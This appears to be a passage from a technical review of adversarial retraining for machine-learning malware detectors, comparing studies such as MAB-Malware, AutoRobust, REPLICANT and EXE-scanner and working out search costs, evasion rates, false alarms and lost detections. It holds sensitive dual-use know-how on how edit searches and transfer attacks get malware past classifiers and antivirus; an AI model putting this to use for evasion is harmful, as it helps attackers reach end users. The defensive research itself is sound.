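| Mokes | 95.83% (46 of 48) | 6.25% (3 of 48) | 0% (0 of 48) |
| Strab | 77.36% (41 of 53) | 45.28% (24 of 53) | 1.89% (1 of 53) |
| DCRat | 96% (48 of 50) | 90% (45 of 50) | 0% (0 of 50) |

Jurečková and colleagues report only percentages. The counts in brackets are inferred from those percentages and the accuracy figures, which suggest test sets of 100 files per family.

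One round of retraining protected the Mokes forest fairly well but did almost nothing for DCRat, where only three fewer files got through. The later rounds stopped the remaining 45. That drop is too large to be chance, and it is the best evidence so far that a defender who stops after one round may have gained very little. Progress was uneven, as the number of new evasive files in each round shows.

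| Family | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 130 | 139 | 5 | 4 | – | 278 |
| Strab | 128 | 118 | 25 | 99 | 1 | 371 |
| DCRat | 155 | 155 | 155 | – | – | 465 |

For Strab, the number of evasive files found fell to 25 in the third round and then rose to 99, so a defender who took the drop as a sign of convergence would have stopped too early. For DCRat, the search found a full batch of 155 in three consecutive rounds, and then the final forest detected every test file. Jurečková and colleagues think some families need a large and varied pool of evasive files before retraining takes effect.

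The pool also changed the make-up of the DCRat training set. It added 465 evasive files to at most 200 malicious and 200 benign originals, so edited files made up more than half of the set. The largest share of edited files in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* was 20%. At least about three quarters of the set was now malicious, which by itself biases a forest towards labelling files malicious. The finished forest still flagged none of the roughly 50 unedited benign test files, but the test included no edited benign programs.

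### How far "near-total immunity" holds

The test sets are too small to support the "near-total immunity" that Jurečková and colleagues describe. If 6% of all Mokes files could evade the finished forest, a test of 48 files would show no evasions about 5% of the time. For Strab, one evasion in 53 files is compatible with a true rate of nearly 9%.

The percentages are also out of all malicious test files, including those the forest missed before any editing. The original Strab forest missed six of its 53 malicious test files. If none of the 41 evasive files came from those six, the evasion rate as defined earlier is 41/47, or 87%. The same adjustment hardly changes the final rate.

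As further evidence, the paper cites a rise in the attacker's average queries per evasive file. For Strab, the average rose from 31 at the start to 3,118 at the end. Only one Strab file evaded the final forest, and 3,118 may be the total for all the Strab files attacked rather than the count for that one. Song and colleagues allowed MAB-Malware 60 attempts per file, and the final forest caught 52 unedited Strab files, which makes 3,120 queries if each file used all 60. Similarly, for Mokes after one round, the reported average of 932.33 over three evasions implies 2,797 queries in total, close to the 2,880 that 48 files would use at 60 attempts each.

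The averages therefore appear to be the total number of queries made on the test set, including failed attempts, divided by the number of evasions. If so, each file withstood about 60 attempts rather than thousands. The ratio is a fair measure of how many queries an attacker needs per evasive file, but it rises automatically as evasions become rarer, so it isn't independent evidence of robustness.

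The design makes the defender's task easier. MAB-Malware generated both the training files and the final test attacks from the same list of edits, so a forest could do well just by recognising the tool's traces. The paper calls the attack a worst case because the attacker has full access to the model, but MAB-Malware does not use the forest's internals.

Each forest also has to recognise only one family. The Mokes forest, for example, can rely on a trait that all Mokes files share and that no edit on the list removes. A deployed detector has to cover thousands of families, and there may be no such trait common to them all. Some test files may also be near copies of training files. Jurečková and colleagues picked the three families because MAB-Malware had succeeded against EMBER's classifier on 73% to 98% of their files, so the starting rates are higher than for malware in general.

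The malware comes from the RawMal-TF collection, while the benign samples are feature vectors from the older EMBER dataset. As in the tests by Imran and colleagues, the detector may therefore rely partly on signs of age or origin that the edits don't change. The Mokes forest made no errors on unedited test files even before retraining, which suggests that the task was easy. Because EMBER contains features instead of files, nobody can run the control with edited benign programs on this data.

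The text and tables are also inconsistent in places. In the text, the number of evasive files found for Mokes falls from 130 to 5 and then 0, but in the table it goes from 130 to 139, 5 and 4. The table's caption states that the loop ends when the search finds no new files, yet the last entries are 4, 155 and 1. According to the text, DCRat's evasion rate rose slightly to 90% after one round, but it actually fell from 96%. The share of malware caught in that test is 0.49 in the text and 0.52 in the table.

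Those may be slips, but one mismatch affects the main result. The second Mokes harvest found 139 evasive files among at most 202 originals, or more than two thirds. That search was presumably run against the same one-round forest that only 3 of 48 test files evaded. A forest is usually more confident about malware it trained on, so evasion should have been rarer in the harvest than in the test. The search may have saved several versions of some originals, but the paper doesn't say so.

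The evidence for other kinds of detector is less detailed. In *An Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust Machine Learning-based Malware Detection*, Ebrahimi, Li and colleagues (2022) alternate between strengthening a reinforcement-learning attacker and retraining the detector. They used 33.2 gigabytes of working malware from VirusTotal. Robustness rose by a factor of 4 for boosted trees, 7 for MalConv and 11 for NonNeg, a variant of MalConv that limits how far added content can lower the score. These factors do not show how much malware still gets through, because a fall in evasion from 80% to 20% and a fall from 8% to 2% are both fourfold. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the method sub-optimal, and the group has since published a fuller framework, *RADAR* (Ebrahimi, Chai and colleagues, 2025).

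### AutoRobust: editing reports instead of files

Cortellazzi and colleagues ran the loop for 15 rounds on a neural network from the commercial antivirus pipeline they studied. The network's input is a summary of what a program did during 150 seconds in a sandbox, such as the files it opened, the Windows settings it changed, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up. The data came from 17,600 malicious programs in three families and 8,600 benign ones.

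The AutoRobust system edits the reports, not the programs themselves. A reinforcement-learning agent changes one entry at a time and can make only changes that a modified program could cause. It can add entries anywhere, since a program can always do something extra. It can replace most names, and AutoRobust then makes the same replacement throughout the report. It can't delete entries or replace system functions, because either change could mean that the program no longer works.

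Each round has three steps.

1. Train a new agent from scratch against the current detector, and save the reports that evade it.
2. Add those reports to the training data with their correct label.
3. Train the detector further on a mixture of original and edited reports.

Cortellazzi and colleagues started each round with a new agent because agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector. A defender who had tested only with those earlier agents would have concluded too early that the detector was robust. For the final test, they trained one more agent, for longer, on reports that neither it nor the detector had seen. They counted only reports that the detector had classified correctly before the agent edited them.

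They hardened two versions of the detector. One separates malware from benign programs. The other classifies malware by family, so an attack on it succeeds when it predicts the wrong family. For comparison, they also trained each version on edits computed from gradients.

| Detector's task | Changes allowed per report | Attack success, no hardening | After gradient-based training | After AutoRobust |
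|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign | 1,000 | 73.8% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Malicious or benign | 2,000 | 80.2% | 71.8% | 1.6% |
| Malware family | 1,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Malware family | 2,000 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The paper summarises this as a fall in attack success from about 100% to about 0%, which fits the family classifier better than the malware detector. It also says final attack success is "always 0", although two of the four results are above zero. The fall is still very large, and the limits on changes were generous, since an average report has only about 1,000 entries. Before hardening, ten changes were often enough for the attack to succeed. Accuracy on unedited reports stayed at about 99%. Gradient-based training barely helped, probably because many of the edits it computes don't correspond to anything a program could do.

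An explanation tool gives some idea of why AutoRobust worked. It finds the smallest part of a report that leads the detector to the same answer as the whole report. For the malware detector, file names at first made up a disproportionate share of these explanations. Their share fell over the rounds, while settings and system functions kept or gained importance. For the family classifier, system functions, the one category the agent can't replace, became the most important evidence. Repeated retraining seems to have moved the detector towards evidence that the permitted edits leave intact, like the detector in the bottom row of the two-edit example.

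The detector resists additions and replacements in a report, but Cortellazzi and colleagues deliberately excluded source code changes, which real malware authors can make. They checked on a handful of running programs that the permitted changes are possible, but did not build a working program for every edited report, which would have taken far longer. They chose the three malware families because they misbehave without a network connection, so other malware may be harder to protect against.

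### What a failed search proves

Cortellazzi and colleagues support their results with a theorem. They call a detector p-robust if it withstands an attack that uses a given set of edits with probability p. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for evading the detector within a fixed number of steps, and 0 otherwise. They prove that a detector is p-robust if and only if the optimal attacker's expected reward is 1 − p. The proof is short because the expected value of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is the probability of success.

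The theorem holds only for an optimal attacker, and a trained agent may not be optimal. If an agent succeeds with 1.6% of reports, the optimal attacker succeeds with at least 1.6%, so p is at most 98.4%. The experiment therefore gives an upper limit on robustness, but a guarantee requires a lower limit. Cortellazzi and colleagues argue that an agent trained long enough to converge will find the optimal policy. In practice, reinforcement learning can settle on a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, and the agent's results would not show that a better one exists.

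To prove that a file has no evasive version, a defender has to rule out every version that the permitted edits can produce. This is feasible when there are few of them. If there are ten fixed edits, each either applied or not, and their order doesn't matter, a file has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and a defender can test them all. But if an edit can place any of 1,000 blocks of content in each of five positions, there are 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ versions, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them.

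Jurečková and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that their results confirm an ε-Nash equilibrium, and that 1.89% is the best a random forest can achieve against Strab with these features and data. In an equilibrium, no permitted edit would do much better than those MAB-Malware found, and no other forest would work much better for the defender, but they tested neither a stronger attacker nor another way to train the forest.

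Finding fewer evasive files each round can be misleading, as the Android study *REPLICANT* shows. In it, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained an attack policy to evade malware detectors by adding fragments of code from benign apps. They hardened seven detectors over 15 rounds, with a new policy in every round. They compared giving each policy the same amount of training with doubling the amount every five rounds.

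| Round | New evasive samples, constant training | New evasive samples, training doubled every five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,776 | 16,209 |
| 5 | 1,930 | 1,717 |
| 10 | 134 | 541 |
| 11 | 88 | 3,444 |
| 15 | 82 | 221 |

When the search's training was held constant, the number of evasive samples it found fell below 100 by round 11. With four times the original training, it found 3,444 in the same round, even though the detectors on that schedule had trained on more evasive samples by then (about 46,000 against 42,000) and should have been harder to evade. The low counts under constant training therefore reflected a search that was too weak for the hardened detectors, but a defender could easily have concluded from them that the detectors had no weak points left.

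When the search stops finding evasive files, a defender can rerun it with several times the budget as a check before deciding to stop retraining. If the larger search also finds none, the case for stopping is stronger, though not conclusive.

### A stronger search gives better training data

McFadden and colleagues also tested whether the choice of search affects the retrained detector. They retrained one set of detectors on samples from REPLICANT and another on samples from APG, an older greedy search that always adds the code fragment with the most useful effect on the score. Both searches used the same list of fragments and had access to the detector's scores. After 15 rounds, they attacked both sets with each search.

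| Training samples from | Attack success, REPLICANT | Attack success, APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT's samples gave better protection against both attacks, even though that training used no APG samples. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety. APG makes the same greedy choice whenever it meets the same situation, so its samples mostly use the same few fragments. REPLICANT's policy chooses partly at random while it learns, and the defender keeps every evasive sample from that period, including many versions of the same app. The two sets of samples may also have differed in size, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

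The averages don't show that a detector trained and tested with a single tool can look much safer than it is. The random forest hardened on APG's samples, one of the seven detectors, let through only 7.8% of APG's attacks but 77.4% of REPLICANT's. The zeros for Mokes and DCRat come from this kind of test, with random forests and a single tool throughout.

Training on samples from the stronger search also doesn't always protect a detector against the weaker one. After training on REPLICANT's samples, one neural network let through 18.2% of REPLICANT's attacks but 51.2% of APG's, slightly more of APG's attacks than it let through after training on APG's samples. A defender therefore has reason to test with several searches, even if one is clearly the strongest on average.

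The list of edits mattered even more than the search. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the code fragments. When REPLICANT attacked with that same half, it succeeded 8.7% of the time. They then gave the attacker the missing fragments in steps, and its success rate reached 91.3% with the full list. For detectors hardened on APG's samples, the rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The fragments all came from the same kind of source and worked in the same way, so an attacker with a new type of edit might do at least as well.

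These results may not transfer directly to Windows. The Android edits only add features, and each feature in this experiment records whether something is present in the app. Windows edits can also change existing values, such as byte counts and header fields. Hardening on REPLICANT's samples also lowered the average F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month of testing, from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. Hardening on APG's samples lowered it to 77.3.

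Ordinary updates can undo some of the protection. Because malware changes over time, McFadden and colleagues also updated the hardened detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, none of them evasive samples. Before these updates, a frozen REPLICANT policy with access to scores succeeded 0.1% of the time, averaged over the test period. With them, it succeeded 19.4% of the time. Adding one round of search and retraining to each monthly update reduced this to 0.6%, and the detectors kept almost all the benefit of the new data. A fresh search would probably succeed more often than the frozen policy in all three cases.

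## What the samples cost to produce

A defender who retrains every month pays each time for a new search, new sandbox checks and a new training run. The time for one round is roughly

time = (originals × queries per original × seconds per query) + (sandbox runs × seconds per run ÷ sandbox machines) + training time

A query here includes both editing the file and running the detector on it. The search can also run on several machines, although an agent or bandit that learns from each file is harder to split up than a search that starts over with each one.

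### A worked budget

In their ransomware run, Anderson and colleagues produced 1,543 evasive files from 50,000 edits, or one for about every 32 edits. They don't report how long this took, but Louthánová and colleagues later measured an average of 5.73 seconds per file for a trained gym-malware agent. If the average file needed two to ten edits, each edit and its query took 0.6 to 2.9 seconds. At that speed, 50,000 edits would take 8 to 40 hours, not counting the time the agent spends updating its network.

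Cortellazzi and colleagues ran each program in the sandbox for 150 seconds, which they describe as a lower bound for recording its full behaviour. Running each of the 1,543 files once takes 64 hours on one machine. The stricter comparison, which runs the original and the edited file three times each, takes up to 386 hours. Cortellazzi and colleagues gave each virtual machine four processors on hardware with 32 cores, so about eight could run at once without sharing a core.

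Decision trees train quickly. Anderson and Roth needed three hours, but their training set was larger than the one in the ransomware experiment. They also spent 20 hours preparing features, which mostly has to be done only once because a new round adds only the harvested files. At the same rate, preparing 1,543 files would take less than two minutes.

| Step | Amount of work | Hours, one sandbox machine | Hours, eight sandbox machines |
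|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,000 edits at 0.6 to 2.9 seconds | 8–40 | 8–40 |
| Sandbox | 1,543 runs at 150 seconds | 64 | 8 |
| Training | One set of boosted trees | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 75–107 | 19–51 |

Training MalConv, by contrast, takes ten days, longer than the search and the sandbox checks combined. A defender with a tree-based detector therefore saves the most time by adding sandbox machines, while a defender with a large neural network saves the most by fine-tuning it instead of training from scratch.

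The yield of the search also depends on the malware. With the same 50,000 edits, the search produced one evasive file per 20 edits on the BrowseFox adware and one per 81 on Virut. Producing a working evasive file takes more edits on average, because some evasive files fail the check that they still work. On the VirusShare collection, the agent needed 24 edits per evasive file. If eight in ten of those files work, as in the small sample that Anderson and colleagues ran, each working file took 30 edits.

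### Published running times

Of the Windows retraining loops described so far, only MDEA has a published breakdown of its running time. Wang and Miikkulainen used a server with four GPUs and 16 CPUs. Each cycle took about 24 hours of evolutionary search, and training the detector took about 10 hours. Ten cycles took about 12 days, most of it spent on the search. Ten cycles of 34 hours would take about 14 days, so retraining was probably quicker than the first training run.

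Those 12 days include no sandbox checks. If each cycle had produced evasive versions of half of the roughly 6,600 malicious training files, running each version once in a sandbox would have added 138 hours per cycle on a single machine. That is nearly six times as long as the search took. This may help explain why so few retraining studies check their files.

Louthánová and colleagues timed five generators on one server with a 64-core processor. The first two in the table use gradients to change bytes in the old DOS header.

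| Generator | Detector attacked | Limit per file | Average seconds per file | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial DOS | MalConv | 50 iterations | 99.27 | 31.13 |
| Full DOS | MalConv | 50 iterations | 169.08 | 104.53 |
| GAMMA, content at end of file | MalConv | 500 queries | 87.61 | 39.28 |
| GAMMA, content in new sections | MalConv | 500 queries | 118.47 | 69.44 |
| Gym-malware | Boosted trees | 10 edits | 5.73 | 7.52 |

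Gym-malware is fast here because it makes few queries. Assuming every search used its full query limit, each query took about 0.2 seconds with GAMMA and 0.57 seconds with gym-malware. The detectors also differed, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the methods.

The figure for gym-malware also excludes the time spent training the agent, estimated above at 8 to 40 hours for 50,000 edits. The trained agent saves 82 seconds per file compared with the faster version of GAMMA, so it has to process between 350 and 1,750 files to save as much time as its training took. If the defender trains a new agent in every round and collects only a few files each time, the agent may never reach that point. Wang and Miikkulainen give speed as one reason for choosing evolutionary search, which they found two to three times faster in practice than reinforcement learning.

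The kind of edit can affect production time more than the search method does. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured about 5 seconds per file for an attack that adds bytes at the end. An attack that moves pieces of code took 487 seconds, and one that replaces instructions with equivalent ones took 908, because both require analysing the program's code to change it safely. They estimate that in earlier work, training a single MalConv model on such files took between 12 and 463 days of processor time.

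A shorter search can be enough for training. Lucas, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, found that training on lower-effort versions of an attack usually made a detector more robust to the full version. In their best case, the success rate of one attack fell from 90% to 5%.

### Seven years or 45 hours

The sum changes completely when the detector judges behaviour instead of the file. AutoRobust's agent needs the detector's answer after each change to a sandbox report. With real programs, the defender would have to build a new version after every change, run it for 150 seconds and pass the new report to the detector. Cortellazzi and colleagues estimate the time for this as

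hours = edits per round × rounds × 150 ÷ 3,600

Fifteen rounds of 50,000 to 200,000 edits each would take 31,250 to 125,000 hours, or 3.6 to 14 years. The paper gives the average as seven years, which corresponds to about 98,000 edits per round. Editing the reports directly took 45 hours, a 1,360-fold reduction from the seven-year average.

The formula assumes one run at a time. A hundred sandbox machines would cut the seven years to less than four weeks if the agent could work on many programs at once.

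A search against a static detector needs no sandbox, so the defender can save time without extra machines by running only the files that evade detection. In the worked budget, a run after each of the 50,000 edits would take 2,083 hours, while running only the 1,543 successes takes 64 hours. This cuts the time by a factor of about 32, which is the number of edits per success.

A defender could do the same with AutoRobust by searching on edited reports, then building and running only the programs whose reports evade the detector. If finding an evasive report took 100 edits on average (an invented figure), the seven years of sandbox time would shrink to 26 days. But much of the search may be wasted on broken programs that the check later rejects.

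Cortellazzi and colleagues see an advantage for defenders here. An attacker has to produce a working program, but a defender can train on a report edited to match what such a program would produce. This saves time, but it helps only if the edited reports are accurate. Otherwise, the defender trains the detector on behaviour that no modified program would show.

### Cheaper substitutes and the cost of testing

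Other researchers have tried training on examples that need not correspond to working programs. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared AIMED, which edits real PE files and takes 45.3 seconds per example, with a gradient attack that changes only the feature vector and takes 0.002 seconds. Training on feature-only examples of this kind fully protected a detector of botnet traffic, but it failed to protect the malware detector, however many examples they used. The feature-only examples changed the malware's features in different directions from real edits, and by much less. Lucas and colleagues (2024) had more success with GreedyBlock, which overwrites blocks of a file with bytes chosen by gradient to mislead the detector. The resulting files don't run, but the blocks imitate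 the way real attacks insert content. Their best model took 258 hours (about 11 days) to train, compared with 173 days for the most robust earlier model. The strongest of seven attacks succeeded against the new model 17% of the time, down from 33% against the earlier one. The method needs gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees.

The 258 hours don't include testing. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 models with different settings and spent several months attacking them to find the best one. They chose it using the same 100 malicious files on which they report its robustness, so the 17% is probably somewhat optimistic.

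Any defender faces a smaller version of this computing load, because the loop ends with another search, which the formula for one round doesn't include. In the earlier work that Lucas and colleagues describe, testing took an average of 17 days of computation per detector. Each attack ran five times on 100 files, against 39 saved versions of the model. To reduce the load, Lucas and colleagues predict a model's robustness from quick measurements, such as its resistance to the five-second attack, and run the slower attacks only on the most promising models. This saved 50% to 80% of the computation.

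### What the attacker pays

The defender needs many evasive files in every round, but an attacker may need only one that works. Most of the attacker's effort goes into files that never evade the detector. If the search gives up on a file after a fixed number of edits, then

edits per evasive file ≈ edits on the successful file + limit × (1 − evasion rate) ÷ evasion rate

Anderson and colleagues allowed up to ten edits per file in their ransomware test, and the median success took one. At an evasion rate of 12%, there are about 7.3 failures for each success. Each failure uses all ten edits, so one evasive file takes about 74 edits in total. The table gives the totals for other evasion rates.

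| Evasion rate | Failed files per success | Edits per evasive file |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (before retraining) | 7.3 | 74 |
| 8% (after retraining) | 11.5 | 116 |
| 1% | 99 | 991 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9,991 |

By this estimate, a round that would take the defender 75 to 107 hours adds 42 edits to the attacker's work, or between 24 seconds and two minutes. Even that gain is uncertain, since the fall from 12% to 8% may be chance. The attacker's work rises steeply only when the evasion rate is close to zero. This is how the average for the Strab family could go from 31 to 3,118 queries when a single file got through.

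The calculation assumes that the attacker will accept any program that evades the detector. An attacker who must disguise one particular program can't switch to another if that one fails, and may find no evasive version at all.

The comparison also leaves out how many people each side's work affects. The defender retrains once per update, which protects every customer. The attacker's file stops working once analysts find it and add a signature, so a long campaign needs a steady supply of new files. But retraining would add only 7 to 33 hours to the work of making 1,000 evasive files, still less time than the defender spent on the retraining. Since a hundred hours on one server is a small expense for an antivirus company, the ratio matters less than whether the extra queries are a real obstacle to attackers.

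### When more queries deter an attacker

Extra queries hinder an attacker when the defender limits how many can be made. Anderson and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker can only submit files to an online service and read the label. Suppose such a service accepts 50 files a day from each account. An attacker who needs 74 queries finishes in two days, and one who needs 116 finishes in three, so a modest gain in robustness hardly matters. With 991 queries the attack takes 20 days, and with 9,991 it takes 200. A long series of nearly identical files also gives the operator a chance to notice the search and block the account. The limit is less effective if an attacker can open many accounts.

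A detector that runs on the customer's computer has no such limit. Anyone with a copy can query it as fast as their hardware allows, and the vendor doesn't see the queries. At 0.6 to 2.9 seconds each, 9,991 edits take 1.6 to 8 hours. For this kind of product, it is safer to assume, as Cortellazzi and colleagues do, that the attacker has the model and knows its features and training data. Whether the search finds an evasive file at all then matters more than how many queries it takes, because the attacker can easily make more.

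Some attackers don't need to query the target. They search against a different model and rely on the edited files evading the target too, which researchers call transfer. Louthánová and colleagues tested this with 530 malicious files that all their chosen antivirus products had detected before editing. The files that gym-malware edited to evade a tree-based model then evaded the products 44% of the time on average, ranging from 19% to 67%. GAMMA's files evaded them 11% of the time on average when it added new sections, and under 1% when it added content at the end.

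Anderson and colleagues saw a similar effect on VirusTotal. The median number of engines that flagged a ransomware file fell from 52.5 to 16.5 out of 65 after the agent's edits. Random edits lowered it from 44.5 to 9.5, so the transfer didn't depend on anything the agent had learned. They caution that VirusTotal doesn't run the vendors' full products.

Other evidence suggests that transfer to commercial products is much rarer. According to Louthánová and colleagues, the developers of MAB-Malware found that more than 80% of attacks transferred between machine-learning classifiers, but at most 7% transferred from those classifiers to commercial antivirus. Damaged files may account for part of the difference. Louthánová and colleagues dropped files that VirusTotal couldn't analyse, but they didn't check whether the rest behaved like their originals. In a test of single edits by Song and colleagues,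 only 37% of files still worked. If the same were true of the gym-malware files, and working files evaded as often as broken ones, the 44% would fall to about 16%.

Increasing the number of queries needed to evade a detector doesn't protect it against transfer attacks, in which the attacker finds evasive files by searching against another model and never queries the target. A defender can measure this threat separately by running such a search, checking the evasive files in a sandbox and counting how many the retrained detector misses.

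## False alarms, lost detections and deployment

Retraining can lower the evasion rate but still leave customers worse off, because the new detector may flag more legitimate programs or miss malware that the old one caught. The defender has to measure both effects before replacing the old detector.

### False alarms at a million files a day

Suppose a vendor's customers scan a million files a day, 990,000 of them benign and 10,000 malicious, and attackers have edited 200 of the malicious files with a search tool. All figures in this example are invented.

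| | Old detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate | 20% | 5% |
| Edited files missed per day | 40 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| False alarms per day | 99 | 495 |
| Hours of work at ten minutes per alarm | 16.5 | 82.5 |

The update stops 30 more malicious files a day but adds 396 false alarms, or about 13 for each extra detection. The new detector needs ten analysts, up from two. A vendor with three analysts can't use the update, even though it cuts evasion by three quarters.

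The vendor can raise the threshold until the false positive rate returns to 0.01%, but then more edited files get through. If the evasion rate at the new threshold is 18%, the updated detector stops only four more files a day than the old one. A fair comparison therefore sets both detectors to the same low false positive rate.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many benign files. In a test of 20,000 such files, a rate of 0.01% produces two false alarms on average and a rate of 0.05% produces ten. A test of 30,000 files with no false alarms shows only that the true rate is below about 0.01%, with 95% confidence.

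An average false positive rate can also hide a problem with one kind of legitimate program. Software makers often pack their installers, and packing was a common successful edit in gym-malware's searches. A detector retrained on the evasive files from those searches is trained on many packed files labelled malicious, and may start to flag packed installers. If 1% of the benign files in the example are packed installers, a 4% false positive rate on those 9,900 files accounts for all 396 extra alarms. A random test set of 20,000 benign files would include only about 200 packed installers. The defender therefore needs separate collections of packed installers and other unusual programs, as well as the edited benign files that show whether the detector reacts to traces of the editing tool.

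### Counting lost detections

In *Updating Windows Malware Detectors*, Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) measure regression by comparing the old and new detectors file by file. A malware flip is a malicious file that the old detector caught and the new one misses. A goodware flip is a benign file that the old detector passed and the new one flags. They warn that a goodware flip on a Windows component could crash the operating system.

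A retrained detector can miss many files that the old one caught, even if the overall detection rate barely changes. In one test, the old detector caught about 5,320 of 16,323 malicious files and the retrained one caught about 5,134, a net loss of fewer than 200. But the retrained detector missed 2,305 files that the old one had caught, or 43% of the old detections, and caught about 2,100 that the old one had missed. Attackers already have the malware that is no longer detected, so they can reuse it as soon as the update goes out.

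### EXE-scanner compared with retraining

EXE-scanner avoids malware flips by leaving the old detector in place. It is a second set of boosted trees that checks only the files the old detector labels benign. A file passes if both detectors consider it benign, so the scanner can add detections but never remove one. It can still add false alarms:

combined false positive rate = old detector's rate + share of benign files that only the scanner flags

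Kozak and colleagues trained the scanner on 100,000 benign files and 119,411 edited malicious ones. They left out unedited malware because the old detector should catch it. The edited files came from seven generators, including gym-malware, GAMMA and MAB-Malware. The paper doesn't describe any sandbox check of the edited files.

The old detector was a set of boosted trees trained on EMBER's files. Kozak and colleagues compared the scanner with two ways of updating these trees. One continued training the trees on the scanner's data, and the other trained a new model on both EMBER's files and the scanner's data. The test set contained 24,202 benign files, 1,930 unedited malicious files and 14,393 edited ones made from originals outside the training set.

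| False positive rate | Result | Old detector | With EXE-scanner | Continued training | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Edited malware caught | 91% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| | Unedited malware caught | 91% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| | Malware flips | – | 0 | 31 | 169 |
| | Goodware flips | – | 0 | 56 | 154 |
| 0.1% | Edited malware caught | 52% | 78% | 65% | 87% |
| | Unedited malware caught | 52% | 60% | 68% | 82% |
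| | Malware flips | – | 0 | 64 | 630 |
| | Goodware flips | – | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.01% | Edited malware caught | 32% | 71% | 38% | 32% |
| | Unedited malware caught | 37% | 47% | 40% | 25% |
| | Malware flips | – | 0 | 242 | 2,305 |
| | Goodware flips | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Malware flips include edited files, which is why the last count exceeds the number of unedited ones.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the three approaches catch similar shares of edited malware, and the scanner causes no flips. The choice is harder at 0.1%, the upper limit Nguyen and colleagues give for production systems, because the new model catches far more malware of both kinds than the scanner but loses 630 earlier detections, about 7% of the total. The scanner clearly leads only at 0.01%. That comparison is fragile because 0.01% of the 24,202 benign files is about two files, so a few unusual programs could have moved the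 thresholds a long way.

The scanner caused no goodware flips in this test because Kozak and colleagues set the thresholds on the test files themselves. The old detector had already used up the permitted false alarms, so they had to set the scanner's threshold high enough to add none. The retrained models had the same total number of false alarms, but partly on different files. With 1% false alarms permitted, each detector flagged about 242 benign files, and the old detector had passed 154 of those flagged by the new model.

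Kozak and colleagues also tested the detectors on files from 2022 to 2024 without changing the thresholds. The scanner again added no false alarms, which is better evidence because nobody had set its threshold on these files. But at the 1% setting, it raised detection of edited malware only from 69.6% to 69.7%, about ten files in 8,076. Continued training reached 77.9%, while the new model fell to 51.8%. At the 0.1% setting, the new model caught under 8% of edited malware, compared with 47% for the old detector. All the methods therefore need regular updates, and a new model that looks best on files from its own period can do much worse than the old one a year or two later.

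Training time is a weak argument for the scanner when the detector is a set of trees. With the features already extracted, training took 290 seconds for the scanner, 24 seconds for the continued training and 23 minutes for the new model. The scanner is more useful to someone who can't retrain the main detector, such as the user of a commercial product. Kozak and colleagues paired it with ten antivirus engines on VirusTotal. At a strict threshold, it raised detection of edited malware from 76–97% to 89–98%, with no new false alarms. At the 1% setting, it added four false alarms among the 24,202 benign files. Kozak and colleagues call this increase negligible, but at the same rate the vendor in the earlier example would have 164 more false alarms a day.

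### A fresh search against EXE-scanner

The edited files in that comparison were made by attacking other models and then replayed. Kozak and colleagues also ran new searches against detectors with the scanner attached, starting from 500 malicious files. The table compares the two tests for four of the seven searches.

| Search tool and main detector | Caught by main detector alone | Caught with scanner, replayed files | Caught with scanner, fresh search |
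|---|---|---|---|
| AMG agent, trees | 45% | 94% | 87% |
| GAMMA, MalConv | 64% | 96% | 99% |
| MAB-Malware, trees | 26% | 76% | 39% |
| MAB-Malware, MalConv | 9% | 90% | 18% |

The replayed files in the last row clearly give a false picture. They make the scanner seem to have almost solved the problem for MalConv, yet a fresh MAB-Malware search still gets 82% of its files through. GAMMA does badly against the scanner, but it had only 100 queries per file. Its result also fits a SHAP analysis by Kozak and colleagues, which found that the scanner detects GAMMA's files partly by their number of sections, which GAMMA can't avoid increasing.

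For MAB-Malware, the scanner relies partly on total file size. Kozak and colleagues warn that this could make it flag large legitimate programs, so the false-alarm test should include them too.

They did not run new searches against the two retrained models, so their results don't show whether retraining or the scanner works better against an attacker who adapts.

### Penalising lost detections during training

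A defender who replaces the old detector can train the new one to agree with it where it was right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, by Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, presents such a method for image classifiers. The paper also extends the idea of regression to attacks, defining a robustness negative flip as an example that no permitted change could make the old model misclassify, but that some permitted change can make the new model misclassify.

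These flips occur even when the new model is more robust on average. Angioni and colleagues compared seven published image classifiers in pairs. Replacing one with a more robust one still made between 2.5% and 6.3% of the test images newly vulnerable. In one replacement, the share of images that an attack could make the model misclassify fell from 44.15% to 36.70%, yet 3.25% of the images became newly vulnerable.

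A defender can make the same count for malware by running equal searches against the old and retrained detectors, starting from the same original files. Because the searches are partly random, a second run against the old detector would show how many flips are due to chance.

The training method starts from a model that is already more robust, called the source model, and adjusts it. For each training example x, an attack first looks for the altered version x′ with the highest loss. With one score per example, the loss is

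γ·ℓ(s(x′), y) + α·½(s(x′) − s_source(x′))² + β·c·½(s(x′) − s_old(x′))²

Here s is the score from the model in training, y is the correct label and ℓ is the ordinary loss. The second term keeps the model close to the source model. The third keeps it close to the old model, but only where the old model was right, because c is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

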